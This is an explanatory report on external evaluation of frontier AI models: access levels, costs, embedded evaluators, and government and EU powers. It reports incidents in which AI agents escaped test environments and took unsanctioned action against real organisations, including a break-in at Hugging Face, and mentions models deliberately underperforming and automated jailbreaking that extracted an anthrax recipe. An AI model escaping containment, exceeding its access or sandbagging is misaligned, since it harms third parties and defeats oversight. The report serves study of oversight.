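# Who supplies the capacity to evaluate and oversee advanced AI, and what happens when a main supplier withdraws

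## What it takes to evaluate and oversee an advanced AI model

Evaluating an AI model means testing what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, evaluate their own models before release. Governments and independent groups test many of these models again, because a company selling a model is a poor judge of whether it is safe.

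Oversight is the wider term, covering any scrutiny of AI developers by people outside the company's chain of command, whether or not they have the legal power to change anything. Some researchers want a much stricter version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the word "auditing" for third-party evaluation of a developer's systems and practices and checks on the developer's own safety claims, both based on deep access to non-public information. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is one of the largest public testers in the world, but even it falls short of that standard, because its researchers do not learn how companies train their top models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

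Outside evaluators need access to the model, computing power, expert staff, money, and the authority to test and publish. An evaluator's capacity is how much of these five it can use, and a supplier is anyone who provides one of them. AISI's description of itself lists its staff, funding, computing resources and priority access to top models, but does not mention authority. A few AI companies, governments and philanthropic funders supply most of what outside evaluators use, so one supplier's withdrawal can matter a great deal.

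### The five inputs

Model access is permission to test a model, plus the technical means to do so. The most basic form, called black-box access, lets an outsider type questions and read the answers, as any customer can. Deeper access lets testers examine the numerical activity inside the model or use a version with the safeguards switched off. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, a tester with only black-box access may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the information or its safeguards blocked the answer. Two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have given AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards for some of its work in this area.

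Evaluators need computing power to run both the model and the environment they test it in. A test of hacking ability needs a simulated network for the model to attack, and the simulation has to contain the model. Containment can fail. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations.

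The staff need unusual skills. The Star describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When plain requests failed, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe.

Money buys much of the rest, but its source affects how sure the evaluator can be of keeping it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and asked whether the provider of each resource could take it back at will. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it runs, but credits for a company's services as only partly under the evaluator's control.

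Evaluating an advanced model takes authority as well as money, though authority is harder to observe. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, which is control over what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, funding and access that the test requires. In a 2025 joint exercise among government institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and nothing in the published record indicates that Kenya ran a model. Across the twelve projects that Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators with design authority but no infrastructure authority never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and was coded from documents, but the pattern is what one would expect, since anyone who can stop a test has influence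 over it.

Outside evaluators can lack authority even after a serious incident. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

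More of one input can sometimes make up for less of another. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how far into a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. For estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, queries and computing power mattered more than access. For catching a developer that passed off the answer to one input as the answer to another, access was decisive. For detecting lies by large language models, only the first layer of internal access was crucial, and more queries and computing power helped modestly. The largest auditor had only 200,000 parameters, and the specific trade-offs surely do not carry over to a simulated cyber-attack. But an evaluator that lacks access can probably still ask for more computing power instead on some tasks, while on others this would not help.

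### One test from start to finish

The inputs can be traced in one case, AISI's cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Anthropic put an early version into internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review. In Anthropic's own tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic also chose which outside groups got access, including government organisations. It gave them a pre-release snapshot, a copy of the model saved during development, and let them decide how to test its cyber capabilities. The Star reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model.

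AISI supplied the test, which it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Its staff, funded by the British government, had tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023 and had built a simulated corporate network named "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 linked steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

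The testers gave the model ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Developers usually charge by the token, and AISI does not state who paid. This matters because the budget partly determined the finding. The model got further the more tokens it used, up to the limit, and AISI expected it to get further still with more. An evaluator with a tenth of the budget would have reported that the model was less capable.

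Mythos Preview took over the entire network in three of the ten attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. AISI also pointed out that its networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the results concern small, weakly defended networks.

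AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, summarises outside cyber tests without naming the testers. The results closely match AISI's, though the card puts the network attack at over 10 hours of expert work. Anthropic used the outside results in its own risk assessment. It also made the decision about release, restricting the model to a small number of partners who would use it for defence. AISI has no regulatory power and could not have ordered or forbidden this.

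The finding was soon out of date. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded on "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and on "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to an AISI post quoted in Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). A test result applies only to the version that the developer handed over, and the same is true of safeguard tests. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

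### Who does the testing

Developers' own teams can learn the most about a model because they know how they trained it, can test versions without safeguards, and can start months before anyone else. But they also report to the company that wants to release it. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement on how a model's capabilities affect the company's risk assessment. In the Mythos Preview system card, the company admits that it discovered oversights late in its evaluations that had put it at risk of underestimating the model, and that it relies more and more on subjective judgement.

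Government institutes test models from several developers and can share what they learn with security agencies. Besides AISI, the main one is the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI by October 2026). SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that it has completed more than 40 assessments under voluntary agreements with the main American developers, who sometimes provide models with reduced safeguards. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar bodies.

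Independent evaluators are nonprofits or companies outside both government and the developer. Two research organisations, METR and Epoch AI, tested Mythos Preview before its release. Independent evaluators can publish without a minister's approval, but they have no public budget or diplomatic weight to support a request for access. Independent evaluation today relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can run rigorous outside evaluations.

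Regulators have legal authority, which the others lack. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the accompanying Code of Practice requires developers to involve independent external assessors under specified conditions. A regulator can therefore create demand for evaluations that others carry out. But regulators do not necessarily design the tests they run. Adan and colleagues class the AI Office as a body that, in the international joint testing exercises, ran tests others had designed.

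### Which products of evaluation are public goods

In economics, a public good is one that a party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. A good is excludable when its owner can withhold it from particular users. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses these two properties to sort goods into four kinds. Its contributors come from institutions including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The table pairs the paper's examples with the inputs and products of evaluation.

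| | One party's use leaves less for others | One party's use leaves no less for others |
|---|---|---|
| **An owner can withhold it** | Private good: an oil reserve. In evaluation: computing power, funding, specialist staff | Club good: an academic journal. In evaluation: unpublished test results |
| **Nobody can easily withhold it** | Common good: ocean fish stocks | Public good: a stable climate. In evaluation: published findings, open-source tools |

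AISI's post on Mythos Preview sits in the bottom right, since anyone can read it and reading it doesn't use it up. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* later gathered the public evidence on the model's hacking abilities, which depended on others having published. AISI also gives away software, including a collection of ready-made tests (Inspect Evals) and a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough (optstop). These tools are only close to public goods, because running them on a new model still takes access and computing power.

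Model access belongs in the top row. A developer can grant it to one government and refuse another, even though the second government's tests would take almost nothing away from the first. Unpublished results are also excludable. The Star reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Some of that secrecy is justified, since publishing a working method for extracting an anthrax recipe, for example, would be dangerous. But it also lets the supplier of the findings decide who learns from them.

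Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to AI safety as a whole, of which evaluation is a part. A company pays the full cost of making its model safer, but everyone benefits, so markets will tend to provide too little safety, and governments may likewise wait for others to pay. The paper distinguishes the good itself, safe AI systems, from the means of providing it. Computing infrastructure, research funding and specialist talent are scarce, and their owners can withhold them. Knowledge from safety research spreads much more freely, though patents or trade secrets may hold it back for a while.

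Blomquist and colleagues see three main limits. First, calling safety everyone's responsibility may weaken the obligation on the few companies and states that could act. Second, safety work is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable, which gives states a reason not to share it. The paper lists testing protocols among the things that can be separated from capability research, and evaluation frameworks that require sophisticated AI reasoning among those that cannot. Third, safety requirements written by richer countries may hold back the development of poorer ones. The paper offers all this as a research agenda rather than a policy.

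The worry about responsibility seems the most serious one for evaluation. Citizens of any country can help stabilise the climate by emitting less, but testing a model before release requires the consent of the company that built it, and perhaps of that company's government. AISI gets early access through voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In September 2026 it did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The following month the UK's AI minister confirmed that AISI was testing other new models, but conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

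## How developers give outsiders access to their models

Anthropic and OpenAI run their most capable models on servers they control. Outsiders test these models through a connection that the developer can narrow, slow down or cut. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, this connection often allows only black-box querying, and anything more is at the developer's discretion.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what an evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluation lasts. A company can be generous with one and restrictive with the others. An evaluator with full control of a model for three days may well learn less than one with ordinary access for a month.

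### What an evaluator can learn at each level

Outsiders can test a released model through ordinary use, which requires only an account. Charnock and colleagues point out that the commercial product's safeguards hide what the model could do without them, and that limits on the number of requests can leave a tester with too few answers for a statistically meaningful result. The test also comes too late to affect the decision to release the model. The developer can replace the model with a new version at any time, after which outsiders can't repeat the test.

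Some developers therefore let chosen outsiders use a model before release. OpenAI says it has done this since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged for outside teams to use their own methods to test long autonomous tasks, deception, the planning of laboratory work and hacking, among other things. The company still decides who takes part and which version of the model they get.

A developer can let evaluators test a model with safeguards off in two ways. It can supply a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests, or it can switch off the classifiers, which are separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Either way, the evaluator gets closer to measuring what the model can do without safeguards. By running the same test with and without a filter, the evaluator can also estimate how much protection the filter gives. Charnock and colleagues count both as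 black-box access, because the evaluator only sends prompts and reads answers. Developers have reason to be careful, because a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack.

Evaluators get a different kind of evidence when they can read a model's chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before answering. It can help them tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, a refusal or deliberate underperformance. It isn't conclusive, because the written reasoning may not match what the model actually computes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers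 then approved which non-public information could appear in the public one.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen data. An evaluator who can do this may bring out dangerous abilities that the developer's safety training has suppressed, which gives a better idea of the worst case. At about the same level of access, the evaluator can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token, which helps with rare events. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who samples 1,000 answers will miss it about nine times out of ten. But the tester can calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, though a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways.

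An evaluator with full access to the model's internals can also read and alter its numerical activity and calculate which changes would most affect its output. The evaluator can then search systematically for inputs that break the safeguards, while a black-box tester has to guess. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning alone had missed.

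Developers rarely grant access at this depth. One worry is theft. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and deeper access could reveal more. But a developer can allow much of this work without handing over the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Evaluators can work through an interface to the developer's servers or in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards like these can probably keep the risk manageable. These arrangements also let the developer end access at any time.

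Evaluators may also need material that they can't get from the model itself, such as training data, source code and the company's own test results. For a 2025 review of a pilot risk report by Anthropic, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a 2026 review, METR used a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public version left out, and answers to more than two dozen questions. OpenAI once offered METR much less: a statement, which an evaluator can report but can't check, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results.

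### Time, usage and the right to publish

The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but evaluators often get much less. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models work covertly against their developers, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually run their existing tests and find the obvious weaknesses, but they lack the time to design new tests for the model or repeat the ones that went wrong. A short evaluation that finds nothing dangerous is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

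If evaluators get more time, the developer's staff must supervise them for longer, and the release may be delayed. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators end up testing a different version from the one customers get.

Evaluators need enough tokens as well as enough time. Mythos Preview got further in AISI's simulated network the more tokens it could use, so a developer that caps an evaluator's usage may prevent it from finding some dangerous capabilities, even if the developer doesn't mean to hide them.

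The most open conflict has been over what evaluators can publish. Some contracts can bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an Indian Express article that carries Reuters reporting. Technology companies typically insist on such clauses, but the clauses are a bigger problem in safety evaluations, because the details of how a company trained or monitored a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence that something is wrong.

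Evaluators who hope to be invited back also have a reason to be tactful, even when the developer has no contractual veto. Staff of METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, carried out the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. They obtained a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit to OpenAI, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave. But they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

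### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. The argument for embedding is that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, while some of the worst problems arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident, which no test of a final version could have caught. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument applies to any outsider who sees only the final version.

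Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. OpenAI then published principles for outside assessors, which allow the company time to fix problems before the findings come out, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

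In negotiations, both companies sought terms less generous than their pledges. As late as 5 October they wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

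A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work inside the company. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's terms at OpenAI. METR's terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, and Apollo's come from Mowshowitz and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

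| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people, with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| **What they can see** | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
| **What the company can withhold** | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, though it may share the last after internal approval | Information, on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property |
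| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the employees |
| **Publication** | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

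Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was down for a week and Apollo can't find the logs, OpenAI can keep this out of the report by declining to confirm it, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined. The rule protects OpenAI against hearsay, but it limits what Apollo can report from conversations with staff, which are one of the main reasons for working on site.

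The other assessors at OpenAI have different terms. METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, but can use only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

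Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes it as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised. Mother Jones is harsher, but its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Judging by the published terms, the critics seem right, because OpenAI offers its assessors only some of the resources its own researchers use.

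Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to employee access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrowly defined work and need approval to publish. Anthropic's first embedded partner was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic admitted in its announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

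Formal access is of little use if employees are afraid to talk to outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC reporting in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders.

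### Voluntary agreements and legal powers

AISI and the US centre both rely on voluntary agreements, so a company can legally decline to hand over its next model. A third party can also hinder access. According to The Indian Express, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 made the American arrangement more formal but not compulsory. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the order directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It expressly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so a developer can offer fewer than 30 days or none. The period ends when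 the developer shares the model with other partners, which may be well before public release. The main benefit for the US government is getting access first, which could mean a later start for everyone else. A bill introduced in November would make reviews mandatory.

Only the European Commission has a legal right to demand access. Article 53 of the AI Act sets basic duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for those whose models pose the greatest risks, including evaluating the models and reporting serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can require documents and information under Article 91. If these are insufficient, the Commission can itself evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.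 Article 92 lets it request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101. Article 93 also allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A Commission spokesman publicly raised this possibility in September after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

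So far, the Commission has publicly used only its power to ask questions. It sent its first requests in late August 2026, on the 29th according to Mondaq or the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Among other things, it asked the largest companies how they had used outside experts to test their models. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specifically how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that investigations were possible, but neither she nor the Commission had announced an evaluation under Article 92.

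It is also unclear how early the Commission can step in. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) describes a power to evaluate models before release. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official has said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that some legal experts doubt the Act covers even such escapes. AISI regularly sees models before release, although it cannot compel access. The Commission can compel a company to give access to a model on the European market, but it may still need the company's cooperation to evaluate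 an unreleased one.

### Open weights

A developer can also publish a model's weights for anyone to download. An evaluator with a copy and enough computing power can then do nearly everything described above, including fine-tuning the model and studying its internals, for as long as it likes. It can publish the results without anyone's approval, and others can repeat the test on exactly the same model years later.

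The developer cannot take back access to downloaded weights, because the copies run without its help. With a closed model, it can cut off a user by disabling their account. After releasing weights, the developer can still remove the original download, ask websites to delete other copies and keep its next model closed. It may also have a legal claim against some users who breach its licence. But it cannot find every private copy, and anyone who has one can make more.

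The same permanence makes open weights a dangerous way to secure access. People who want to misuse the model also keep their copies, and they can fine-tune away its refusals. This is why Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning tests especially valuable for models that users can modify. If an evaluator finds a serious danger after release, the developer can't effectively withdraw the model. A recall order from the Commission could stop further distribution but would not reach the copies already made.

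Outsiders who have only open weights also lack much of what an embedded evaluator would see, such as training records and how the company monitors its own use of the model. They get the weights at release, too late to warn of problems beforehand, and gain no right to test the next version.

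## What evaluation costs and which governments pay for it

An evaluator with access to a model still has to pay to use it. The cost of running a test is:

number of tasks × attempts at each task × usage per attempt × price of usage

Evaluators usually measure model usage in tokens. AISI's ten attempts with Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" could use up to a billion tokens in total, so each dollar charged per million tokens would add as much as $1,000 to the cost.

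The evaluator also has to build the tasks, work out how to get the model's best performance (called elicitation) and read the results. The cost of this work is mostly staff time and can easily exceed the cost of running the model.

### A worked example

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate the maximum cost of a whole test. The test has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. It gets one attempt at each problem, and each attempt ends after $300 of usage or 72 hours of working time. Testing one model should cost at most 68 × $300 = $20,400, and testing the five models that Epoch chose should cost at most $102,000.

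If every attempt ran to the 72-hour time limit, an evaluator with a week of access would have to run at least 34 at once, which a developer's cap on requests might prevent.

The main run cost more than planned. The only model to score was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved two problems. OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so Epoch's software calculated the cost using an older model's prices. The real prices turned out to be about twice as high. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the attempts that reached the spending limit had actually used $545 to $572 each, which implies a bill of about $36,000 to $38,000 for this one model. The paper's own figure of roughly $20,000 matches the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by excluding a third solution, which had cost $405. Any evaluator that tests a model before release can have this problem,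 because the developer may not have announced a price.

Epoch also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 problems at a cost of over $220,000, about eleven times the nominal cost of the fixed-budget run. Only about $4,600 of that was spent on the 14 successful attempts.

An evaluator can easily miss an ability by testing for it only once. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the five problems only once in three attempts each. If its true success rate on such a problem is one in three, a single attempt will miss the ability two times out of three. An evaluator who wants less than a 5% chance of missing it needs eight attempts, since (2/3)⁸ is about 4%, and must budget for eight times the usage. Missing a solution hardly matters in mathematics, but it would matter much more in a test of whether a model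 can help someone make a biological weapon.

### Building the tasks and reading the results

Epoch got its tasks cheaply because other people had done much of the work. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, had already catalogued over 1,200 Erdős problems. Contributors to a Google DeepMind project had translated 50 of the 68 conjectures into Lean, and the organisation that develops Lean supplied the program that checks the proofs. Epoch used AI to translate the other 18, and Bloom reviewed the translations.

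Lean also makes the results easy to check. Adamczewski and Bloom contrast this with First Proof, a project that accepts proofs in ordinary language. Thirty expert referees reviewed its 39 submissions, two or three for each, and the project would have to repeat this effort for every new AI system. Tests of dangerous abilities are probably closer to First Proof, because no program can check whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work.

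An evaluator may want a person to review answers even when a program can check them. In another Epoch test of unsolved problems, each model gets four runs per problem and up to a million output tokens per run. A program checks the answers, but a solution counts towards the headline score only after a mathematician confirms it, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

Elicitation takes skilled labour too. A model's score depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, so evaluators have to try several setups. They also need to read long transcripts to find out whether a model guessed the answer or failed because the question was faulty.

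Philanthropic funders have paid for some of this work. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant to measure how well human mathematicians do on an earlier FrontierMath test and help ensure the test captures everything a model can do. The grant is more than three times the planned cost of running one model on the Erdős problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* acknowledges a grant from Schmidt Sciences that supported the test that gives models four runs.

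### Why testing the newest models costs more each year

Testing the best model of the day has become more expensive, even though tokens have become much cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined test results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025 for three benchmarks, on science, mathematics and software engineering. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the record-setting model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

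Both trends can hold at once because the best models are larger and write much more before they answer. If the price of computation falls to a tenth of what it was, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the better score costs ten times what the old one did.

The direction of the trend is more certain than its speed. The estimate for the newest models is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Across all models, including weaker ones, Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running the software benchmark stayed roughly constant, though for some models a run had risen to thousands of dollars. They left out newer tests in which models work for a long time with tools, and they describe these tests as becoming prohibitively expensive. Many tests of hacking ability are of this kind, so their costs may well be rising faster.

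It becomes cheaper each year for a government to check whether a cheap model can now do what only the best models could do a year earlier. A government that wants to find new dangers faces rising costs, because it has to test the newest models.

An evaluator can cap its spending, as Epoch did, but a tighter cap can make a model look less capable, as AISI found with Mythos Preview.

### The Institute for Progress's estimate for the US centre

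The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated in 2026 what the US evaluation centre would need for the work the Trump administration had assigned to it. IFP spoke to members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its estimates with staffing at similar institutions, including AISI.

A "limited" centre would cost $26m a year. It could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but would have to drop many secondary tasks. An "equipped" centre, able to do everything on the list, would cost $84m. Of this, $24.6m would go on developing tests and standards, $13.7m on running evaluations and monitoring the field, $10.2m on sharing findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5m on bringing AI experts into government.

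These four items come to $52m. IFP then adds managers and support staff, plus 10% for overheads. It allows another 10% of the combined staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing power. Each technical post costs about $350,000, which covers a salary of $195,200 and other employment costs. IFP uses this rate for all staff, but acknowledges that it is too high for administrators and too low for senior technical hires.

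Developing tests is the largest item, and the estimate for it may be too low. IFP assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs major changes, so the staff who built it can move on to other work. Recent tests have become outdated much faster. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the test's 68 previously unsolved problems by 29 October 2026, within three months of Epoch choosing them. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The test was still valid for every model that Epoch had evaluated, because none had a published training cutoff later than June, but future models may have been trained on the answers. On another test, "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview's success rate doubled within about a month. To keep up, a centre would probably have to continue building tests.

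The 8% for computing power is also doubtful, because IFP derives it from staff costs rather than the number of tests, and the price of running the newest models changes independently of salaries. If the total is the base plus 18%, the base is $84m ÷ 1.18, or about $71m, and computing gets about $5.7m a year. That seems generous at 2026 prices, since it would pay for about 280 runs at $20,400 each, or about 26 campaigns like Epoch's $220,000 one.

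The table applies the range Gundlach and colleagues found. It assumes that the centre spends all its computing money on using the newest models and runs the same number of tests every year, and that the base stays the same. The percentages are shares of that base.

| Yearly rise in the cost of a run | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $5.7m (8%) | $17m (24%) | $51m (72%) |
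| 18 times | $5.7m (8%) | $103m (144%) | $1.8bn (about 2,600%) |

The bottom row is not a plausible forecast, since a developer would find few customers for a model that expensive. The top row is probably too high, because some of the money would go on simulated networks and on older or smaller models. If only half went on the newest models, a threefold yearly rise in their price, with other prices unchanged, would take computing to 16% of the base after one year and 40% after two. So 8% looks sufficient at first but probably not for long. A centre that couldn't get more money would have to run fewer tests, cap them more tightly or ask developers for free usage.

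### What the British and American governments pay

The US centre had about $15m for the 2026 fiscal year, according to IFP. Congress appropriated up to $10m, and most of the rest came from a temporary source, a $10m loan spread over two years from a federal fund for modernising government technology. For 2027 the president requested $27m, about the cost of IFP's limited version. The administration prepared that request before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

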